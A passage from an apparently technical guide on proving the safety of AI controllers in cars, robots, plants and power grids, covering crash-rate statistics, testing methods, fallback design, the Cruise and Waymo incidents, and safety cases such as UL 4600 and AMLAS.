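The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo's benchmark includes an allowance for unreported injuries, but the same allowance would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the wider urban area and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most.

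Weighting by location is reasonable because dense streets have more crashes, but a fivefold gap between two careful baselines is large. Even if the lower baseline is right, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64% below it after the allowance for unreported injuries. The 90% reduction that Waymo gives for the city may be too high, however.

Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer reportable crashes in San Francisco and 76% fewer in Phoenix, and Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain part of the difference. The researchers could also have misjudged which crashes were reportable, because they relied on descriptions written by the companies. If they had missed half of the reportable Waymo crashes, the overall reduction would fall from 68% to 37%.

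Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found several ways in which the federal crash reports can mislead:

- **Empty cars.** About half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside to be hurt. This accounts for around 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone.
- **Towing.** Operators often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even after slight damage. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and the other party's in 159. Counting every tow as a sign of severity made reversing crashes look ten times as common a part of the driverless record as of the human one.
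- **Labels.** Waymo records a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote one. A researcher who selects only the first label gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

Waymo replies to the point about empty cars that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good defence of the overall result, but injury figures for occupied and empty cars are still not interchangeable.

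Jang used a language model to sort the reports, and found that its classifications tended to follow the operator's account. According to the damage data, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the damage data to determine which vehicle struck the other. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them, whereas the two counts for human drivers are equal by definition.

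The average driver is also a lower standard than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. So the fleet data can show an improvement on current traffic, but not that a car meets the legal standard.

### Fatal crashes

There is not yet enough data to tell whether Waymo's cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, while human drivers in the comparison were involved in 4,895 over 222 billion miles. At the human rate, 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected in 50 million miles, and the chance of having none would be 33%.

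By June 2026 the expected number of fatal crashes had grown to about six. A fleet's rate would then be significantly below the human rate only if it had at most one fatal crash. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately, and says it has too few miles for a significant result. Its category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, not counting any whose police reports it hasn't obtained, so the result depends on how many of those were fatal.

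If its true fatality rate were half the human rate, Waymo would need around 900 million miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement. That would take about three more years at the spring 2026 pace, or less if the fleet keeps growing. The serious-injury result is encouraging, but using it as a substitute for fatality data assumes that the same improvements prevent both serious-injury and fatal crashes.

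### Sampling scenarios and searching for failures

Most hours of driving are uneventful, so developers can save time by testing the difficult moments. Each way of doing this relies on an assumption in place of the hours not driven, and developers need evidence for that assumption.

**Scenario sampling** divides the operating domain into situations and tests each one. If situation i occurs w_i times an hour and the controller fails in it with probability p_i, the total failure rate is

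λ = Σ w_i·p_i

Suppose that once in every 50 hours of driving, a car meets a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk at night. Testers stage 3,000 such encounters, varied as they are on real roads, without a failure. The upper limit on p_i is then one in 1,000, so this situation contributes at most one failure in 50,000 hours. Ordinary driving would have taken 150,000 hours to produce as many encounters. The calculation assumes that the frequencies are right and that the list of situations is complete, because a situation missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is.

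Developers often take their test scenarios from past crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is relevant evidence about human mistakes, but old crash reports don't include mistakes that only a computer would make.

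**Importance sampling** simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road. To correct for this, it weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of conditions x on the road and q(x) is their probability in the simulator.

Suppose somebody steps out at short range on one trip in 10,000, and the simulator makes this happen on half of its trips. Each resulting crash counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 1/5,000 of a crash. If 40 of 10,000 simulated trips end this way, the estimated rate is

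40 × (1/5,000) ÷ 10,000 = 8 × 10⁻⁷ per trip

If the simulator did not make this situation more common, it would need about 50 million trips to produce 40 such crashes. Running fewer trips this way requires knowing p(x). If people actually step out on one trip in 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The simulator also has to include every important way to fail, because the estimate leaves out any kind of crash that the simulator never generates.

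**Adversarial search** uses an optimiser to look for failures, for instance by adjusting a pedestrian's speed and starting point until the car hits her. It can find faults quickly, and engineers should fix them, but the share of searches that end in a crash is not a failure rate. A search that finds no failure supports a safety claim only if it would have found one had it existed. Engineers can check this by planting known faults and counting how many the search finds.

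**Hardware-in-the-loop testing** connects the real control computer to a simulated machine. It exposes missed deadlines and rounding errors that could go unnoticed in a test on an office computer, and lets engineers simulate a stuck tank gauge 1,000 times without spilling any petrol. It usually runs in real time, so it saves time mainly by skipping uneventful periods. Its results depend on the simulated sensors and actuators sending and receiving the same signals as the real ones, including when they fail.

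Butler and Finelli calculated that testing in software simulation becomes much more practical when a system acts rarely and a computer can test each action quickly. Google's cooling controller decides every five minutes, so it makes 3.6 million decisions in 300,000 hours. If each took 0.1 seconds to simulate and check, the test would take 100 hours. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems often need longer calculations for each decision, and that checking the answers also takes time.

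### Checking the simulator

Engineers usually check a simulator's parts first, for example by comparing simulated braking distances with measurements on a track. They then replay recorded events and see whether the simulated machine does what the real one did.

A stronger test of a simulator is to choose new conditions, record its prediction, and only then run the real machine. Otherwise engineers may adjust the simulator until it reproduces the cases they already have. They should also vary uncertain quantities, such as tyre grip, in the simulation. If a small change turns a safe result into a crash, the safety claim depends on measuring that quantity accurately.

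The zero-failure bound applies to these comparisons as well. Suppose the simulated stopping distance is within 0.6 metres of the real one in all 59 track tests. The tests then support a claim that larger errors occur in at most 5% of similar conditions. Running ten million simulated trips would not reduce this uncertainty about the simulator, even if the trips gave a crash rate of one in a million. A developer can add 0.6 metres to the simulated stopping distance as a margin, but this does not account for conditions that no track test covered, which are often the rare ones that matter most.

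*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planner from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 runs of simulated traffic. It estimated about four crashes per 1,000 miles, some 2,000 times the human rate. The planner received perfect information about nearby objects and traffic lights, so the estimate leaves out perception errors, and the human rate comes from real roads rather than simulation. Even so, the gap is so large that the planner was very probably not ready for the conditions tested. If the two rates had been close, the same simulator would have given much weaker grounds for approving the planner than it gives here for rejecting it.

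### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound does not use anything engineers knew before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference uses that knowledge and makes the least favourable assumptions about anything the engineers did not specify. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked on the formal basis for starting in this way from an expert's judgement in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

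Suppose engineers have confidence θ, from proofs and earlier tests, that the failure rate is no more than ε. They want to claim that it is no more than a less demanding target, p. In the worst case consistent with their belief, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise only just above p, where a long failure-free run is easiest to achieve. After N failure-free hours, their confidence in the claim is therefore at least

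θe^(−εN) ÷ [θe^(−εN) + (1 − θ)e^(−pN)]

For a target of one failure in 100,000 hours and an ε of one in a million, the number of failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence is:

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most one in a million hours | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |

Engineers who start with 90% confidence need less than a third of the 300,000 hours in the ordinary calculation, but they must assume that their 90% is justified. Engineers who start at 50% gain nothing. The 95% here is a degree of belief about this controller, whereas the 95% in the zero-failure bound describes how often the method would give a wrong answer.

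In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, a researcher describes applying this approach to Kalra and Paddock's problem. He considers it more realistic because nobody would put a car on the road without some reason to think it was safe. But he adds that strong claims are still hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. An assessor should therefore ask for the evidence behind θ before looking at the mileage.

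### New software and new places

Operating hours logged before a software update are direct evidence only about the old version of the controller. If engineers are 95% confident that version 1 meets its target and 90% confident that the update made nothing worse, then in the worst case the 5% and 10% doubts add up, and the engineers can be only 85% confident that version 2 meets the target. Further driving can restore the confidence, but a company that updates its software every month may never collect enough hours on one version.

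Waymo pools the data from all its software releases because splitting the miles among them would make the results less certain. That is still a good reason for rare outcomes, but a weaker one for injuries. The difference between its March and June figures implies about 27 injury crashes in the latest 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.67 over the whole period. A single quarter's driving can therefore show whether injury crashes have become much more common, but it would not reveal a new fault that kills someone once in 500 million miles.

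A new environment can weaken the evidence even when the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can have very different reliability for different users, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's results come only from urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison also excludes motorways, and the five cities it covers have little snow. If snow made up 5% of next year's miles and the crash rate in it were 100 times higher, the overall rate would rise about sixfold. The 271 million miles provide almost no evidence against this, so the crash rate in snow has to be estimated from miles driven in snow.

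### Plants and power grids

If Waymo's cars average 15 miles an hour, the fleet collects 300,000 hours of driving in about eight days. The single column at ENEOS would take 34 years to run for that long. Adding plants helps only if their controllers and processes are similar enough to combine their data, and a network trained on one column's simulator may be quite different from the network controlling another column.

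Severe events are also rare. Suppose a grid has a major disturbance once every five years, and its operator wants to show that an AI controller mishandles at most one in 100. The operator would need about 300 disturbances without a failure, which would take about 1,500 years. Pooling data from several grids would reduce the time, but the grids have different lines, generators and protection settings.

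Plant and grid owners therefore have to rely more on simulation and on events they can cause deliberately. The pressure vessel's shutdown is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 200, and it takes about 600 successful trials to support the claim that it meets this limit. In service, a demand occurs only once in ten years. Engineers can run hundreds of trials on a test rig in a few days, but the results apply to the plant only if the rig reproduces the sensor and valve faults that occur there.

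Engineers can also count milder events, such as excursions, in which the AI lets the pressure pass an alarm limit. If one excursion in 1,000 normally leads to a demand on the shutdown, a rise in excursions can be a sign of trouble years before the first accident. But that ratio comes from experience with the old controller, and a learned controller may have fewer small excursions and more large ones. Engineers should therefore count excursions and record the size of each one and how quickly the pressure rose.

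## Planning what happens when the controller cannot continue

Even a controller that meets its failure target will sometimes face a situation it cannot handle, such as a blocked camera or a street where every traffic light is out. The fallback is what the system does next. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so designers cannot assume that every sensor, communication link and member of staff will be available. The fallback therefore needs its own hazard analysis and tests.

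### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Example | Works only if |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A robot arm applies its brakes | The stopped machine is safe where it is |
| Hold | A plant leaves its valves where they are | Conditions stay steady until someone can act |
| Slow down | A delivery robot with a dirty camera drops to walking pace | It can still detect hazards within its shorter stopping distance |
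| Hand over | A car asks its driver to take the wheel | A person is ready and has enough time |
| Switch to conventional control | A data centre's cooling returns to fixed rules | The older controller can cope with the state it inherits |
| Continue with reduced function | A robotaxi fleet stays off motorways | The controller can still do the remaining tasks safely |

The right fallback depends mostly on whether the machine has a safe stopped state. A robot arm bolted to the floor usually has one. If the power fails, springs can apply its brakes and stop it. The main exception is when the arm has pinned somebody and must release them.

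A balancing robot in mid-stride cannot stop safely by locking its joints. With its centre of mass 1 metre up, it would fall roughly like an upright pole, and a lean of 1 degree would grow to about 20 degrees in 1.2 seconds. A better fallback is to crouch or sit down away from people, but the motors, the balance sensors and some controller must keep working until the robot is down.

In a process plant, stopping everything at once can cause the accident. Suppose a reactor holds 10 tonnes of liquid, each kilogram of which takes 2 kJ to warm by 1°C, and the reaction releases 500 kW. If the cooling pump stops, the temperature rises by

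500 ÷ (10,000 × 2) = 0.025°C per second

or 1.5°C a minute, and faster as the reaction speeds up. Closing the feed valve does not help immediately, because the chemicals already inside go on reacting. The fallback has to stop the feed and keep the cooling running. For the same reason, a feed valve should spring shut when it loses power, while a cooling valve should spring open.

A power grid has to keep supplying electricity. If the AI that schedules its generators fails, operators can hold the last schedule while each generator's own speed control absorbs small changes. If demand climbs by 50 MW a minute, 500 MW of reserve runs out in ten minutes, so the conventional scheduling software has to be running by then.

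Under official guidance, owners should define when they will return to conventional control, but the switch can disturb the process. If the AI has a valve 70% open and the idle conventional controller's last stored command was 30%, the valve will jump to 30% when that controller takes over. Engineers can prevent this by making the idle controller continuously copy the valve's current position.

Waiting also uses energy. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing. If a waiting car draws 3 kW for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, a 10 kWh reserve lasts just over three hours.

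### The Cruise collision

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a San Francisco traffic light alongside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two investigations that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
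|---|---|
| −4.7 | The woman stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane; the taxi is travelling at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her |
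| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect and see the taxi pulling over |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest about 6 metres further on |

The fallback was to pull over and reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this condition may not carry the lowest possible risk.

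Exponent, the engineering firm that investigated the cause, traced the pullover to two errors. According to its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, the taxi's own body hid all but the woman's raised leg from the lidar just before impact. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact, which called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop required after a frontal impact.

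The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. If either error had not occurred, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was.

The software needed to locate her. Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have helped, because after a collision the software already treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The wide-angle left camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. The wheel-speed check that ended the manoeuvre was unrelated to pedestrians. Without it, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

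Exponent doubts that the taxi could have avoided hitting the woman. Koopman uses a calculation in Exponent's report to say that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the collision. They agree about the pullover, since Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

When the sensors cannot rule out a person under the car, the fallback should be safe whether or not anyone is there. Staying still usually meets that requirement much better than moving. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any collision. In the Cruise incident, a wait of even ten seconds would have given the remote assistants a chance to intervene. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

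Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), Cruise told the US regulator that the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary, and the company has since ceased operations. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pullovers because the public had criticised its cars for blocking streets. That criticism was reasonable in itself, as became clear two years later when Waymo's cars did wait for people.

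### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

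Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that the first signals failed by noon without causing its cars notable trouble. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

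Those percentages are a poor measure of the harm, which depended on where the cars stopped. SFCTA (2026), the city's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. SFCTA also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars.

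Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right. It is sensible for a car to request help at a dark junction, but the company needed enough people to answer requests from hundreds of cars.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

The average number of busy assistants is the number of vehicles, times the requests each makes per hour, times the length of a request in hours. If 1,000 vehicles each ask once an hour and each request takes one minute, that is

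1,000 × 1 × 1/60 ≈ 17 assistants

At six requests an hour, it is 100.

Employing 17 people would not be enough even on a normal day, because requests arrive in clusters and some take longer than others. If 1,000 requests arrive at random each hour and their lengths vary randomly around one minute, standard queueing theory gives these results:

| Assistants on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait across all requests |
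|---|---|---|
| 17 | 91% | 2.7 minutes |
| 20 | 34% | 6 seconds |
| 23 | 10% | 1 second |

Six extra people nearly eliminate the wait. The last row also matches the staffing ratio in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or 23 per 1,000.

A power cut breaks the assumption that requests are independent. Suppose traffic lights fail and each car asks for help six times for every hour it spends moving. The 1,000 cars at first make 100 requests a minute, but 23 assistants can answer only 23. The queue grows quickly, then slows because stopped cars make no new requests. Within about half an hour it levels off at around 750 waiting cars, with an average wait of 32 minutes. The wait would be longer if unusual requests also took two minutes each instead of one.

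These request rates are invented, because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven US companies questioned refused to disclose how often their cars receive remote assistance. To judge whether that assistance is adequate, an assessor needs this figure, the length of requests and the peak request rate in past emergencies.

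Hiring 100 assistants for a rare event would be expensive, so reducing the requests and acting before the queue forms is better. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars there need to ask less often. In the example, an operator who took 55 minutes to suspend the service would act after the queue had peaked.

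Waymo's changes should help in the next power cut, but they do not cover every event that many cars could fail to handle at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams in a storm that November because they could not navigate flooded streets. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that the company recalled its cars the same month over closed freeway lanes and junctions under manual control, such as those where police direct traffic. A general limit on how many cars may wait in traffic lanes would cover causes that nobody has listed.

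### When many units fall back together

During the power cut, some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS observes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car separately. This problem would not appear in a safety argument about one car, because each car did roughly what its designers intended.

The power grid has a similar problem with data centres. When a short circuit elsewhere makes the voltage dip, a data centre's protection equipment may disconnect it from the grid and switch it to backup power. This equipment is ordinary and not a form of AI control, even where the data centre is training AI. Disconnecting protects the computers, but if 30 data centres drawing 50 MW each disconnect during the same dip, the grid suddenly has 1,500 MW more generation than it needs, about the output of a large power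 station, and its voltage and frequency rise.

NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) says that many unexpected disconnections of this kind have occurred in the eastern and Texas grids since 2022, and that planning studies did not predict them. It includes the draft of an alert, the third NERC has issued at its highest level. Climate Solutions Law (2026) confirms that the alert came out on 4 May and says companies "must do" its seven actions. The draft says the actions are not mandatory, though companies had to report their progress by 3 August.

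The draft asks grid planners to find out at what voltage each data centre disconnects, when it reconnects, and which single faults could make many of them disconnect together. It also asks transmission owners to work with data centres on staying connected through brief voltage dips, as far as the equipment allows. Reconnection also needs planning, because if all 30 came back at once, the grid would suddenly be short of 1,500 MW. If each waited a random time of up to ten minutes, demand would return at about 150 MW a minute.

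AI controllers with the same software and alarm thresholds will tend to fall back at the same moment. The hazard analysis for a fleet of identical controllers should therefore cover what happens if one unit falls back, if a tenth do, and if all do.

### Handing over to a person

A person who takes over has to notice the request, understand the situation and then act. The UN's Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself. At 30 m/s, the car travels 300 metres in that time, and the controller has to keep driving safely over that distance after requesting a takeover. Handover is therefore suitable for predictable limits, such as the end of a mapped motorway, but is a poor response to a sudden sensor failure.

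The reactor is a better candidate. With 30°C between its normal temperature and the danger point, an operator would have somewhat less than 20 minutes to restore the cooling.

Markey's office found that one-way delays between cars and remote staff averaged 100 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the company, with one worst case of 500. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car moving at 10 m/s travels 5 metres, not counting the time a person needs to react. That is acceptable if the car is waiting at a junction, but far too slow if a child runs out. Companies generally have remote assistants advise the car rather than steer it, and say that the car can reject bad advice. However, the Markey report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

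Operators can also lose the skill they need to take over. Operators of the distillation column in Yokkaichi used to adjust its valves about 35,000 times a year across all shifts. Anyone hired since the AI took over may have had little practice, and would probably have to step in under the hardest conditions, because that is when the AI is most likely to fail. The remedy is regular practice, either on a simulator or by running the plant manually for a shift at a time. This reduces efficiency somewhat, and the owner should account for that loss when calculating the savings from the AI.

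A safety driver's attention is just as unreliable, as the Tempe crash showed. Koopman argues that a safety driver might have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but the driver would have had to stay attentive on a night when almost no other trip required intervention.

People notice things that the software misses. Cruise's remote assistants saw the woman on the taxi's bonnet and heard the bumps, and they were later able to keep the taxi still while firefighters freed her. But Koopman found no sign that they called the emergency services, and Cruise's response team at first labelled the crash as minor. Human oversight deserves credit in a safety argument when the machine can wait safely, the person has the right information, and enough people are available to respond. It deserves almost no credit when a decision is due within a second or two.

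### Testing the fallback

Handover tests should be unannounced and take place while operators are doing their usual other work. The average response time is again the wrong figure to use. By the zero-failure bound, 59 staged handovers support only the claim that at most 5% of similar handovers will be slower than the slowest one observed. Those slower handovers could take any length of time, so the machine still needs an automatic fallback for when nobody responds.

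Testers should also start the fallback from the worst states in which it might be needed, such as a robot in mid-stride or an arm carrying its heaviest load. According to Cruise's recall notice, the danger arose when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. A track test with a dummy in that position might have exposed the fault before release. NERC's draft calls for a similar test at data centres, with a voltage change of at least 10%, where possible, while the computers are installed and running.

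When communication is lost, the machine must treat the link as dead after a set time limit. With a limit of half a second, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels half a metre before it responds. A shorter limit is safer for that robot, but brief interruptions will then cause more needless stops. If this happens once an hour to each of 1,000 robots, the fleet makes 1,000 needless stops an hour. Testers should try slow and intermittent links as well as dead ones, because a late message can be more dangerous than no message.

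A power failure can also disable several parts of the fallback at once. In San Francisco, Waymo began calling cars back to its depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had also lost power. A realistic test would switch off the traffic lights, the depot's chargers and part of the mobile network together, then count how many cars can still reach a place where they don't block anyone.

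## Building the safety case and keeping it valid after changes

The owner of a controller may have a hazard analysis, a proof, timing measurements, test results and a fallback plan, but none of these alone establishes that the machine is safe. A safety case, which the rules for driverless vehicles now require, joins them into one argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use and environment. In practice, somebody who did not build the machine should be able to find the weakest step in the argument.

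### One branch for a warehouse robot

Suppose a wheeled robot carries goods among warehouse staff. The top claim of its safety case is that this robot model, running version 4 of its software, poses no unacceptable risk to people in this warehouse. The operating domain is a dry concrete floor, robot speeds up to 1.5 m/s, loads up to 800 kg and staff who walk at up to 1.6 m/s.

The engineers divide the top claim by hazard, such as collisions, falling loads and battery fires. For collisions, they claim that the robot will stop before it meets a person walking towards it. A filter applies full braking when a scanner detects anyone within 3.2 metres. The brakes take hold within 0.2 seconds and slow the robot at 1.5 m/s², so it stops in another second and 0.75 metres. By the separation formula for shared workspaces, the distance needed is

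S = 1.6 × (0.2 + 1.0) + 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.75 + 0.2 = 3.17 metres

where the final 0.2 metres allows for reach and measurement errors. The collision claim then rests on three others.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The filter orders full braking whenever the scanner reports a person within 3.2 m | A proof about the filter's code | The scanner detects everyone within that distance |
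| The brakes take hold within 0.2 s | A worst-case timing analysis, checked on the robot | The computer runs the same programs, and no more slowly |
| The robot then slows at 1.5 m/s² or more | 300 braking tests | Loads, floor and brake wear match the tests |

Engineers often draw such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows for claims, reasoning, evidence and assumptions. A table also works if it shows the assumptions.

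Suppose a reviewer finds in the braking records that every test used a 300 kg load. The robot weighs 200 kg, so an 800 kg load doubles the total mass from 500 to 1,000 kg. The same braking force then slows it at only 0.75 m/s². If a person walks towards it, the robot will still be moving at about 0.8 m/s when they meet.

The collision claim is false, even though the proof, the timing analysis and the test results are all still correct. Safety engineers call this kind of objection a defeater.

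The owner could repair the argument by limiting loads to 300 kg, or by limiting the robot to 0.9 m/s with heavier loads, which reduces the distance needed to 3.16 metres. The second repair adds a claim that the robot can detect a heavy load, so it needs evidence about the load sensor. If the sensor fails, the robot should default to the limit for a full load. The engineers also have to run braking tests at 800 kg, because the deceleration of 0.75 m/s² has only been calculated. They should record the objection beside the repair so that nobody later raises the speed limit without knowing why it was there.

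### UL 4600, AMLAS and SACE

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, mainly vehicles. It lists topics and known pitfalls that the developer must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no minimum level of performance for the vehicle. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check particular claims in the safety case. For the warehouse robot, one indicator could count stops with a deceleration below 1.5 m/s². Such a stop would contradict a claim even if nobody was nearby, so the owner could learn of the problem before anyone was injured.

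AMLAS, from the University of York, covers a single machine-learning component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each ends with an argument pattern that engineers fill in with their own evidence. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must locate pedestrians correctly from 50 metres away. For the car's neural network, this means the box it draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

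That translation deserves close review, because a network could meet the 10% limit on every box it draws and still miss somebody entirely. AMLAS also assumes that the requirements given to the component are right, which the safety case for the whole machine has to prove. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, and reports that the process produces 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

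SACE, from the same York programme, covers the whole machine in its surroundings. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, it sits above AMLAS and has eight stages. The stages run from the operating context and hazardous scenarios through design to verification, and one deals with the machine leaving its intended conditions. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for complex but known operating domains. The warehouse robot's brakes and loads would belong in a SACE argument. If a learned camera system replaced the scanner, the safety case would also need AMLAS.

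### Independent review and dependent evidence

A team that had a reason for choosing a 300 kg test load is unlikely to notice that the choice was wrong. Hawkins and colleagues require the people who verify a network to be independent of its developers, and how independent depends on the danger. The developers must not see the verification data, because they might fix the network's mistakes on those images without fixing the general weakness.

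The reviewer also has to judge how much confidence the evidence supports. Doubts about individual claims can add up, as they do after a software update, so engineers who are 95% confident in each of the three supporting claims may be only 85% confident that all three hold.

More evidence can raise this figure, but only if the new evidence can fail in different ways from the existing evidence. Suppose simulation and physical tests each miss one dangerous fault in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both miss one fault in 100. If half of each method's misses come from a shared mistake, such as using the same incorrect load, both miss at least one in 20.

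In an AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector is right in 80% of camera frames, and the car follows the majority of several frames to compensate for errors. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But errors in successive frames often share a cause, so the reviewer should ask for the measured accuracy over whole sequences. More generally, listing the sensors, data, simulator and people behind each piece of evidence makes double counting much easier to spot.

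### The Nimrod review

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss.

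The Nimrod Review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. About 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and 30% "unclassified" when BAE Systems handed the work over as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved it without checking it properly, so appointing an outsider was not enough to catch these gaps.

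Critics of safety cases say that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, one of the developers of STPA, has argued that they should instead try to show how it could be unsafe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the published criticisms, along with poor treatment of uncertainty, too little guidance on building good arguments, and dependence on the regulatory culture.

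Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, have people who know the equipment write them, and rename them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Others have proposed arguing separately about the risk and about confidence in the evidence, so that readers do not miss doubts in a long document. Recording defeaters and attaching performance indicators to claims are further responses to the same criticism.

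These are real improvements, but a company can still fill its safety case with weak objections it already knows how to answer. Reviewers should therefore be free to raise their own objections, and the owner should reward them for finding a serious one.

### What to do when something changes

A safety case applies to one version of a machine in stated conditions. When either changes, the owner needs to find out which parts of the argument still hold:

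1. Record exactly what changed, including software versions, network weights, prompts, hardware, suppliers and the site.
2. Find every claim that depends on it, directly or through another component.
3. Repeat the tests and proofs behind those claims, plus a fixed set of situations that the old version handled correctly.
4. Release the change to a few machines first.
5. Monitor the performance indicators against limits set beforehand.
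6. Return to the previous version, or restrict the machine's use, if a limit is broken.

The second step is tedious in a long document. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes developing a system around an evolving, model-based safety case and doing some of the assurance work while the system is operating. It demonstrates this on an underwater vehicle.

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
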